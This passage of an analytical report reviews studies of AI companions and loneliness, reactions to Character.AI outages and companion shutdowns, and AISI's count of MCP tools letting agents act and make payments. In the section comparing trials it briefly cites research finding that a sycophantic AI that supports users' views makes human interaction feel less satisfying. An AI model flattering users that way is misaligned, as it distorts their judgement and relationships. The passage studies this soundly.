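This is strong evidence of an effect, because the groups were large and randomly assigned, and the researchers had registered their outcomes in advance. But the effect could be small. In the registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that even 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

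It is less certain that the AI caused the harm. As in the trial of warm chatbots, the researchers did not ask anyone to discuss personal matters without an AI, so some of the harm could come from dwelling on one's problems for a month. Being told to confide in a machine every day might also remind people that they have nobody else to confide in. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to call somebody or go out. That seems more plausible than a shortage of time, since a short daily chat would take up little of an evening.

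Zhao and colleagues found the reverse pattern in a trial where participants gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Loneliness fell, and it was still lower two weeks after participants had started using AI again. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks, which may lead to more social contact. Rumination cannot be the main explanation here, because most participants used AI for work and errands.

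### From human to AI support

A month of conversation can also change whom people want to talk to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day over 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the trial and randomly varied the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke.

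Before and after the month, participants said whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those whose daily conversations were personal, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics, which suggests that the content of the conversations mattered, not just a month of using a chatbot.

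Shi and colleagues argue that people often slide into emotional reliance. For example, a worker might ask an AI for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague who will receive it, get a kind reply, and go to the AI first next time. The result for open-ended conversations fits this account, though some participants in those conversations may have meant to discuss personal matters from the start.

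A change in preference does not by itself show harm. People tend to become more comfortable with anything they practise for a month, and a man who had never told anyone about his panic attacks may be better off telling a chatbot than staying silent. Participants also only stated their preferences. Showing that AI was replacing human support would have required tracking whom they turned to after the study.

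### A year on Character.AI

Trials rarely last long enough to study established relationships with AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months, between September 2024 and May 2026. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and came to use it more for companionship. But heavier initial use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Zhang and colleagues found only small indirect links, of −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale, for people whose use had continued. Heavier users at the follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

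The researchers interpret this as companions displacing human contact. They measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is unclear. Something else, such as a move to a new city, could also explain all three. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the follow-up survey, so their later well-being is unknown.

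Another year-long study suggests that loneliness and using chatbots for company each lead to the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that among adults in four English-speaking countries, loneliness predicted turning to chatbots for company, and such use predicted more loneliness later. This is better evidence than a single survey, though a third factor could still cause both.

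### Where chatbots helped

The clearest long-run benefit comes from an app built to improve well-being. Julie Cachia and colleagues gave some of 486 students at three US institutions an AI app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health*. Students with the app reported better mood, more resilience, a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness.

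Comparing the app with a waiting list favors the app, because the students on the list got nothing, knew it, and had no reason to expect to feel better. Part of the benefit could come from the attention, or from having any daily exercise to do. The French trial has the same weakness, but there it may have exaggerated the harm.

General companionship also helps in the short run. In experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), published as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a friendly, empathetic version reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, a helpful version reduced it much less, and a useless one had no effect. The effect recurred when people talked to the chatbot every day for a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that the companion reduced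 loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, but describes the relief as temporary.

Over a longer period, a human stranger did better than a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 students in their first term at university spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student, or keeping a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot eased bad moods, but only students who texted another student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to continue afterwards. The human pairs had some advantages, because they had met briefly in person first and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, though meeting someone is part of what a new student needs and a chatbot can't offer it.

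### Whether the results conflict

| Study | People | What they did | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | One 20-minute talk about a personal problem | Talking to the same AI about a hobby | No difference in well-being after two to three weeks |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | A personal AI conversation every day for 28 days | Usual habits | More loneliness, less satisfaction with life |
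| Shi and colleagues | 981 people | Five minutes a day with GPT-4o for 28 days | Non-personal AI conversations | Preference for support moved from humans to AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 14 days without AI assistants | One day without | Less loneliness, more time with people |
| UBC News | 296 new students | Two weeks of texting a chatbot | Texting a student, or a journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
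| Marginal Revolution | 486 US students | Six weeks with a well-being app | A waiting list | Better mood, less loneliness |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Participants in short experiments | 15-minute companion chats, once or daily for a week | Other activities, or a stranger | Less loneliness in the short run |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 at follow-up | Their own use over about a year | No assigned comparison | Small indirect links with lower well-being |

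Most of these results are compatible. The short experiments that found relief do not contradict the longer ones that found none, because a conversation can lift someone's mood at the time and still leave them lonelier at the end of the month. The French participants seem to have experienced both, and the chatbot in the student trial also improved mood without reducing loneliness.

AISI's null results are also compatible with the harm found in the French study, because the comparison group in both AISI trials talked to an AI too. A harm common to all chatbots would not show up as a difference between the groups.

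The French trial and the Flourish trial are harder to reconcile. Both compared using AI with having no assigned activity, lasted about a month or more, and measured loneliness, yet they found opposite effects. The most obvious difference is the product. Flourish delivers short well-being exercises, whereas the French participants chose their own tool and talked to it. Prompting a student to invite a flatmate for coffee could plausibly reduce loneliness, while listening patiently to complaints about the flatmate could increase it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which compared an AI that supported users' views with a neutral one, suggests another way an agreeable listener might do harm. But the two trials also differed in country, age and size, so the role of the product remains a guess.

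The small amount of use is a problem for all the experiments. Five minutes a day for 28 days is 140 minutes in total, which someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would exceed on the second day. The Character.AI panel includes people whose use is closer to that, but it has no random assignment.

Researchers could test the product's role directly by randomly assigning lonely adults to use a well-being app, use an ordinary chatbot, keep a daily diary or do none of these for several months. Results from the diary group would show how much of the French result came from dwelling on personal problems, and results from the ordinary chatbot group would show whether the app's exercises matter. The researchers would also need to record whom participants called and met, because people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may not notice that they are seeing less of their friends.

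## What happened when an AI companion service went down

When the companion app Character.AI went down on 10 June 2025, posting on its Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times the normal rate. Many of the posts were negative, and some users described anxiety, restlessness and lost sleep. The AI Security Institute presented this as evidence on emotional dependence. The surge shows that some users reacted strongly, but not how many, and much of it could be ordinary anger at a broken app. Later studies of companions that were shut down or permanently changed provide better evidence of attachment and some guidance on how to end a service less painfully.

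### Why an outage is useful to researchers

Participants in the four-week trial reported some sadness when their conversations ended, but they had used the AI for a month at most and knew when it would stop. A server fault can cut someone off without warning from a companion they have confided in for two years, which an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers do.

An outage is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to any one of them. People who choose to give up an AI companion may do so because they have met a partner or fallen ill, so any change in their mood could have many causes. An outage cuts off all users at once, whatever is happening in their lives. If thousands of them become upset in the same hour, the outage is the likely cause.

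An outage leaves no control group, because every user loses access. Researchers have to compare users with themselves before the outage, or with people who use something else. The timing may not be random either, since unusually heavy use can make servers fail. Users also lose a companion and a working product at the same time, so it is hard to know which loss upsets them.

### The surge on Reddit

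The AI Security Institute (AISI) followed the Character.AI forum, which had about 2.5 million members, over several days that included more than one outage. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during the outage AISI used as its example, the rate reached roughly 1,000. AISI also found "large numbers" of posts in which users described symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some had slept badly or neglected their responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

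AISI does not give a number for those posts. In its blog post on the findings, it says more cautiously that "some" users had withdrawal symptoms or changes in behaviour. AISI doesn't appear to have published a paper or method note on the analysis, although it cites papers in its report for its findings on political persuasion. Outsiders therefore cannot check how it sorted posts into positive and negative, how it identified symptoms, or whether the other outages produced surges of similar size.

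AISI's chart gives the date as 10 June without a year, but the year is almost certainly 2025. AISI published its report in December 2025, which rules out the five-hour Character.AI outage on 10 June 2026. The forum's size also fits, since *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that a Reddit community on AI companions had 2.3 million members in March 2025. IsDown's *Outage in Character AI* (2025) records another fault, lasting 23 minutes, on 12 June 2025.

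If the year is right, ChatGPT was also failing that day. OpenAI reported that about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed at the peak, with the worst disruption between 10am and 4pm UK time. Tom's Guide (2025) reported that most users waited a whole working day for a fix. Some Character.AI users may therefore have lost their usual substitute too, which would make the reaction larger than if only one app had failed.

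### How many people reacted

A thousand posts an hour on a forum of 2.5 million members is one post an hour for every 2,500 members. Even if every post came from a different person and the surge lasted six hours, only 0.24% of members would have posted. At 33 posts an hour, the forum gets about 800 posts a day, so nearly all members posted nothing, although AISI describes its analysis as covering the online activity of more than two million Reddit users.

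The 0.04% doesn't measure how many users were distressed. Many members may have left the app long ago, and many others were asleep or at work and never noticed the fault. If 100,000 members had tried to open the app in that hour, 1,000 posts would represent up to 1% of them. Some people who were upset will have commented on other people's posts or said nothing, while many of those who did post were probably only annoyed. The surge is therefore evidence that some users reacted strongly, but it can't show how common that reaction was.

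### Complaints, jokes and free time

People complain when any service fails. They also go to Reddit to ask whether it has failed for everyone, and a post like "it's down again" would probably count as negative even if the writer wasn't distressed. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes Character.AI users flooding Reddit with complaints about advertisements, usage limits and guardrails even while the app was working.

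An outage also gives people time to post. Those who had planned to spend the evening chatting with a character can go to the forum instead, where many others are in the same position. Many of them will joke. A teenager who writes "day one of withdrawal, I have started talking to my mum" may not be distressed at all, but software that searches for the word "withdrawal" would count the post as a symptom.

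Some of the distress is real, though. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, describes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down, but notes that an outage did not distress every user. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI described feeling empty, and one felt guilty for abandoning the characters. These accounts also come from people who chose to write about their difficulties, so they show that such reactions occur but give little indication of how often.

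The most useful comparison would be with outages of online games and social networks, which people also use daily and miss when they fail. Researchers could pick outages of similar length and time of day, estimate how many people each one affected, and have readers judge a sample of posts for sincere distress without knowing which service had failed. If a game's forum also saw a thirtyfold surge and just as many reports of lost sleep, the Character.AI result would be weak evidence about companionship. AISI's interpretation would be far better supported if the surges were similar but sincere distress was much more common among Character.AI users.

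AISI reports no such comparison. The closest available is *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), which studied reactions to a 2024 ChatGPT outage and found frustration, humour, anxiety and attempts to cope. Anxiety during an outage is not specific to AI companions, since a student with an essay due at midnight has reason to be anxious about losing ChatGPT without any emotional tie to it.

### When the change is permanent

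Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied lasting changes rather than temporary faults. They collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of these cases, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after.

Software classified each post by whether its language suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of words linked to grief. The researchers then estimated how far each measure departed from its previous course. In simplified form, the expected level on day t is:

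α + βt + γx + D(θ + ψt)

Here α is the forum's usual level and β is its existing trend. The term x is the same measure on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and including it helps remove the effect of events that upset everybody. D is 0 before the change and 1 from the day it happens. The researchers mainly wanted to estimate θ, the immediate jump, and ψ, the change in the daily trend afterwards.

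They measured the share of posts showing distress rather than the number, so a surge in posting would not by itself raise their figures. The table shows the immediate changes in odds that passed their statistical filter, and a dash means none did.

| Language suggesting | Average jump | Extra jump if the change cut off part of the relationship | Extra jump if users got no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
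| Anxiety | 10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Depression | – | 9.7% | 7.7% |

The average effects are small. If 2% of posts normally suggested suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The interval for that estimate includes the possibility of no change. The estimate could still pass the filter, which limits how often an effect points in the wrong direction but does not require each interval to exclude zero. Stress declined by about 0.4% a day after the initial jump. At that rate, the increase would disappear in about two weeks.

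The study may overstate the typical effect. Except where users lost access completely, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a record of users objecting to it, so changes that nobody minded are missing. The classifiers also rely on words and short phrases, and could misread "they killed my boyfriend" when the boyfriend was a chatbot. The mix of people posting may also have changed, since a shutdown could bring distressed users to a forum they rarely visited. When a change cut off part of the relationship, the language of grief became more intense but also more positive, which doesn't fit a simple account of distress. Users may have been sharing fond memories.

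The control forums show what else was happening online at the time, but not how film fans or Alexa owners react when they lose something of their own, so AISI's analysis still lacks that comparison.

### Missing a habit or missing someone

Do and colleagues review cases suggesting that people can grieve for a companion even when the app still works. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users mourned a partner who no longer seemed to be the same person. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested at losing a friend, although ChatGPT was still available with a newer model. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder, this user felt rejected, despite knowing it wasn't human,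 and stopped using it.

This pattern differs from withdrawal in addiction. A smoker whose usual shop is closed can buy the same cigarettes elsewhere and feel better. If people simply craved conversation with an AI, another chatbot should satisfy them too.

China's new rules in 2026 created a rough test of this. In April, five state agencies issued measures, effective 15 July, on AI services that simulate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The measures prohibit companies from inducing emotional dependence and from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. They also set requirements for notice of termination and copying of data. Several large companies withdrew or restricted companions that users had created, while others adjusted their services and kept operating.

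*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts about these events on the Chinese social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Many users copied their chat histories and character descriptions to another service, and some rebuilt their companions on their own equipment. Several found that the new version had the right memories but felt like someone else. Others kept their old accounts in case the original came back.

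These users were attached to a particular companion. The study can't show how common such attachment was, because Yuan and colleagues searched for posts about attachment and loss, and people who didn't mind switching apps had little reason to write one. Posts from after the shutdown were also the most likely to have disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions. Of the 34 they selected from that period, 14 were gone, so the study provides less evidence about how people adapted.

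During an outage of a few hours, most users will expect the companion to come back, so their reaction probably has more to do with an interrupted habit, or with having no comfort at a bad moment, than with grief. AISI's analysis cannot predict how the same people would respond to a permanent shutdown, and the studies of shutdowns do not confirm that the posts of 10 June described withdrawal.

### Distress does not prove the relationship was harmful

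Distress at losing a companion, like the sadness in the four-week trial, is weak evidence of harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ongoing relationships by reading 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They searched for signs of "emotional overreliance", meaning reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. This is closer to what AISI calls emotional dependence than to uncritical trust in an AI's answers.

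At least one such sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but only 10.5%, or about 12 of the 114, showed visible harm. Only 9.8% of the users' messages contained a sign. A single message such as "I need you tonight" is therefore a poor warning of harm, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to patterns of recurring and combined signs.

These percentages describe people who were willing to share their private chats, and who may have had less to hide than most users. The researchers also left out 41 chat histories that consisted only of role-play, a common use of Character.AI. The conversations would not show harm that a user never mentioned to the chatbot, such as a lost job.

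### Safer ways to end or change a service

Practical help has the best support in the Reddit data. Do and colleagues counted measures such as exporting conversations, keeping an older model available, refunds, farewell conversations and mental health resources. Companies offered at least one of these in only eight of the 30 cases. Where they offered none, loneliness rose more at the start. The analysis had to separate four risk factors using 19 events, so this association is promising but doesn't prove that the help worked. Companies that plan an export tool may also handle the rest of a shutdown more carefully.

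The evidence on advance notice is mixed. Forums whose users had received poor notice showed no clearly larger jump in distress, although signs of depression then grew by about 1.4% a day relative to other cases. But in an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the difference was greatest among those who were most attached. Notice alone may not be enough. The companion app Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead but gave no practical help, and most of the 58 users Jaime Banks questioned still felt a serious loss, which many compared to a death.

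The Chinese cases suggest that an export tool should come with a way to preserve the companion's manner, since a file of old conversations often wasn't enough to bring back the companion users knew. Keeping the old model available for a while would preserve it better, but a company that is closing may be unable to pay for that. When the maker of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, ran out of money, it released software intended to let owners keep the robot's basic functions working.

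Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) go further in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, arguing that companies should design endings deliberately, which they found no platform had done. In their analysis of online communities, people's reactions depended partly on whether they thought the loss was final and whom they held responsible. An unexplained disappearance leaves both questions open. During an outage, a company could at least tell users that the companion's memories are safe and when it expects the service to return, but none of these studies tested whether such a message would help.

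Safety measures make the problem harder. Half of the 30 disruptions had a safety or regulatory reason, including Character.AI's decision in October 2025 to bar under-18s from open-ended chat. A long farewell period would be kinder to an attached teenager but would prolong access to something the company had judged unsafe for them. Character.AI compromised by limiting minors to two hours a day before removing access. Do and colleagues' model gives each disruption a single start date, so they could not test whether the two-hour limit made the ban easier to bear.

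## Counting the tools that let AI agents act in finance and other sectors

A companion chatbot affects people through conversation, but an AI agent can also edit their files or spend their money. To find out what agents can do, the AI Security Institute counted the software tools that developers publish for them. It found about 5,000 tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. By then, tools that change something outside the model made up about two-thirds of downloads, and more than 1,500 servers were related to payments. These figures are good evidence of what developers have made possible but much weaker evidence of what agents actually do, and they do not measure how much people depend on agents.

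### How an agent pays a bill

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the dominant standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is software that uses this standard to give agents access to an outside service, such as a calendar, web browser or bank account. Each server offers one or more tools, each of which does one job. The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post from March 2026, compares MCP to a universal plug because any compatible agent can use any server.

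Suppose a builder asks an agent to pay a £600 invoice from a timber merchant, and the builder's bank has an MCP server with three tools. The payment might go like this:

1. The agent's software gets a list of the tools from the server, with a description of each one and the information it needs.
2. The model writes a request to use "get_balance". The server passes the request to the bank and returns the answer, £4,200.
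3. The model writes a request to use "create_payment", with the amount, the merchant's account number and the invoice number. The bank saves a draft, but no money moves.
4. The model writes a request to use "send_payment", and the bank transfers the £600.

Reading the balance doesn't change anything in the account. A mistake in the draft payment is harmless if the builder spots it, but money sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover. The agent's software may or may not ask the builder for approval before sending the payment. The bank could also leave "send_payment" off its server, so that the agent could prepare payments through that server but not make them. A server's list of tools therefore shows the most an agent can do through that server.

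### Why public listings are useful to a government

People and firms don't generally tell the UK government when they give an agent access to a bank account, and AISI cannot make AI companies share their records. But many developers publish their MCP servers on open sites such as GitHub, where anyone can read the descriptions and a program can collect them.

T. listings can also appear before company announcements and surveys. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of digital wallets that let agents hold and spend cryptocurrency. A wallet server for the exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official one followed in April. The website announcement of Coinbase's agent wallet came only in mid-2025, and surveys of financial firms had still not covered such wallets when Stein was writing. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey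 firms about AI every two years, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

Stein developed the monitor as part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England. The paper recommends it for early scanning, when regulators do not yet know what to ask. Surveys, interviews and companies' usage records give more detail later.

### How Stein sorted 177,436 tools

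Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Stein found more on Smithery, an online directory of MCP servers. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein dropped duplicates and entries that did not clearly describe any tools, and used a language model to remove documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

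The language model then helped to sort the tools in three ways:

- **Effect.** Perception tools gather information, as "get_balance" does. Reasoning tools plan, calculate or store notes. Action tools change something outside the model, as "send_payment" does.
- **Environment.** Some tools work only within one service, such as a particular bank. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, can reach almost anything online.
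- **Stakes.** Stein matched each tool to a task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and then to an occupation. O*NET includes a survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances.

People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning repeated part of the sorting without seeing the model's answers. Their answers matched the model's on the effect of 81% of tools and the environment of 72% of servers. This level of agreement is good enough for broad trends, but many individual tools could be sorted wrongly.

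The stakes measure is the crudest because it rates the occupation rather than the tool. A tool that renames an accountant's files could get the same rating as one that submits a tax return. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support the less risky tasks in those occupations. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

### From reading to acting

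Monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year. Stein reports that action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months to February 2026. The AI Security Institute's blog post puts the starting figure at 24%, a negligible difference. Among servers published by registered companies, action tools' share grew from 21% to 71%.

Most of this growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that can act. Browser-control tools are also prominent in O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice*, a separate look at the most popular servers. A bank can decide what its own MCP server allows, but an agent with a browser can use any website its user can, and there may be no way for the website to distinguish the agent from the user.

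Action tools make up a smaller share of published tools than of downloads. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, while about half are perception tools. A few popular servers could therefore account for much of the shift. On NPM, one of the two sites that supplied download figures, 13 servers received 79% of the downloads.

The 65% also doesn't measure how much of agents' activity consists of actions. Stein had download figures for servers, not for individual tools, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server lists clicking, typing and scrolling as separate action tools, each download adds three action uses, even if the agent only reads web pages.

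So far, agents seem to help mostly software developers. Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

Most action tools serve medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. High-stakes servers include ones for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, but relatively few exist outside finance. High-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the general relationship between stakes and tools would predict. However, that relationship explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so the comparison adds little to the fact that many finance tools exist.

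Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped to build the servers, such as a coding agent's name in the record of changes. Among new servers, 6% showed these signs within their first month in January 2025, and 62% did in February 2026. The AI Security Institute gives 55% for January 2026. The true shares are probably higher, because code that someone pastes in from a chat window leaves no such signs. But the rise may be less steep than it looks, since many coding agents now add their names automatically.

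AISI concludes that human developers no longer limit how fast new tools appear. That may be right, but the figures do not measure how much of the work AI did, because a server counted as AI-assisted if it had even one configuration file for a coding agent.

### How many servers handle payments

The AI Security Institute's blog post counts 46 servers able to make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 in January 2026. Stein counts 47 and 1,578, but the second figure is for February 2026. Growth from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months is an average of about 31% a month:

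(1,578 / 47)^(1/13) ≈ 1.31

At that rate, 1,200 servers in January would become about 1,570 in February. The two totals therefore fit the same trend, and the difference between 46 and 47 probably comes from a small revision of the data.

Stein describes these servers in the text as able to execute payments, but the caption of the accompanying chart describes them as having "any tools for payments", which could include a server that only displays old invoices. The number of servers that can move money may therefore be well below 1,578, which is about 8% of all the servers in the study.

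Many of the payment tools are for cryptocurrency, probably in part because these are easy to build. A developer can create a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission, and whoever has its private key, a secret code, can spend what is in it. Connecting an agent to a bank account usually requires the bank's cooperation. One server in Stein's examples, base-mcp, takes the user's private key and can then send money without outside approval. The growth in payment servers is therefore a poor guide to how many agents are making ordinary bank payments. Mistakes with these cryptocurrency tools could still be costly for their users, because a transfer may be impossible to reverse.

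### Two scales of autonomy

AISI had already published a smaller analysis in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. From 27,899 listings, the AI Security Institute picked out just over 1,000 servers focused on finance. It used a language model, with human checks, to place each one on a scale according to what it let an agent do:

- Level 1: read a trusted source, such as a feed of share prices
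- Level 2: read and analyse without restriction, for example to research a company merger
- Level 3: enable transactions, for example by managing logins
- Level 4: carry out transactions within limits, such as cryptocurrency transfers
- Level 5: act without restriction, for example by controlling a computer

Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new finance servers fell into the higher levels, with the sharpest rise in the last month. That month's rise is weak evidence of a lasting change, because a few developers publishing several servers at once can raise the share. Stein's later count of payment servers supports the overall upward trend.

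Stein used a different scale, from 0 to 4, that covers only payments. The table applies both scales to the same tools. AISI gave only one or two examples for each level, so some placements in the middle column are interpretations.

| What the tool lets an agent do | AI Security Institute's finance scale (1–5) | Stein's payment scale (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Read a bank balance | 1 | 1 |
| Create a payment request for someone else to complete | 3 | 2 |
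| Pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal | 4 | 3 |
| Send cryptocurrency directly | 4 | 4 |
| Control any program on a computer | 5 | 0 |

The last row, a tool that controls a whole computer, matters most. It is at the top of the finance scale but scores 0 on the payment scale because nobody designed it for payments, even though an agent could use it to log in to a bank and pay a bill. As people switch to general-purpose tools, a count of payment servers will miss more of the ways agents can pay. Stein recognises this problem and suggests also tracking "skills", published instructions for doing a particular task with general tools.

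Both scales describe what a server's publisher says it permits. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it did not check these claims, so a Level 4 server could be an unfinished student project. Yet its report refers to the listings as "usage data", and the executive summary describes agents as "increasingly entrusted with high-stakes activities" such as asset transfers. The analysis shows that developers were publishing more tools for transferring assets, but not whether anyone had trusted an agent to use them.

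### What the downloads leave out

Downloads are slightly better evidence of use, but Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. Downloads also measure installation rather than use. If a company's test system sets up a new virtual computer every hour, it may download the same server 24 times a day without anyone using it. An agent can also make a thousand payments through a stored copy without adding a download. The figures omit servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots such as Claude. Stein accepts that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

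Smithery's records of actual use provide a rough check on the download counts. Software and IT tools made up about 80% of use there in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 90% of downloads in Stein's data. Downloads therefore seem to overstate the share of software work, though software tools are a large majority in both datasets.

The biggest gap is private software. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system has good reasons not to publish the MCP server on GitHub. In a survey by the software vendor Stacklok, *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026), 33% of respondents from financial firms hosted their MCP servers mostly on their own premises or privately. Public listings are therefore likely to be least informative about large financial institutions, where a failure could affect the most people.

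Regional coverage is also uneven. Stein estimates that about half of the downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and 5% from China. Elsewhere in the paper, the American share is 57% and the Chinese share 11%. All these figures cover only 528 servers and rely on one download site, PyPI, whose users are mostly Western. They also locate downloads by internet address, so a London firm that runs its agents in a Virginia data centre would probably count as American. The figures are therefore of little use for estimating how much British firms rely on agents.

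### A larger count

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, reports 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, collected from seven public directories in May 2026. That is nearly four times as many tools as Stein found three months earlier, but the difference is not a growth rate, because Cohere's researchers searched more directories and Stein excluded projects without a star. Both studies found that software work dominates.

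Cohere's researchers also asked whether each tool could do a whole task from the O*NET database by itself. Only 2.6% could, about 18,000 tools. Most of the others that related to recognisable work did only part of a task. The builder's agent used three tools to pay one bill, and paying bills is only part of keeping a firm's accounts. A rising number of tools can therefore overstate how much work agents can take over. The researchers found no tools for 419 of the 923 occupations they examined.

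Cohere treats the 2.6% as a minimum because private tools are missing from the data. Treating it as a minimum is correct only if private tools are more likely than public ones to complete whole tasks. They may well be, since companies often build them for specific office processes, but the public data cannot confirm it.

### Being able to act and being relied on

Financial firms seem to have adopted agents more slowly than the growth in tools would suggest. In the December 2025 Stacklok survey, only 3% of respondents in finance used MCP in production, and 12% had a formal pilot. The survey covered 300 technical leaders in three industries, so if a third of them worked in finance, the 3% represents about three people. In April, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to the Commons Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted agents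 in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

Later reports suggest that adoption has picked up. According to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, at least ten retail brokers and trading platforms connected agents to customers' live accounts between January and June 2026. Such products barely existed a year earlier. In November the FCA said that firms across financial services were moving from experiments to deployment (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The growth in payment tools during 2025 may therefore have been a useful early warning, although these launches do not show how many customers let an agent trade for them.

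A firm can use an agent without depending on it. Two firms might download the same payment server. In one, a bookkeeper approves every payment and could make them all by hand if the agent failed. The other has got rid of its bookkeeper, and nobody left knows which suppliers are due to be paid on Friday. Only the second firm depends on the agent, but both look the same in Stein's data. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of people who had deployed agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a human stepped in. That still doesn't establish whether they depend on the agents, because a person can approve payments without really checking them.

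The concentration of downloads is the most direct evidence in the data about shared dependence. If thousands of agents control their browsers through the same server, a fault in it could affect all of them at once. But a few companies that constantly reinstall the server would produce the same download figures as thousands of separate users.

To measure dependence in finance, Stein proposes tracking agents' share of all transactions, how much agents' transactions cluster in particular markets or at particular times, and whether agents tend to act alike. These measures would also help assess whether linked agents could cause a wider crisis. Banks and payment companies are much better placed than GitHub to supply the data, as long as they can tell an agent's payment from a person's.

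AISI's online dashboard shows monthly installations from November 2024 to February 2026, a short period in a fast-changing field. Stein expects this way of counting tools to stop working if agents start to build their own as needed, because those tools would never appear in a public directory.

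## How dependence on AI could become systemic failure, and the research AISI funds

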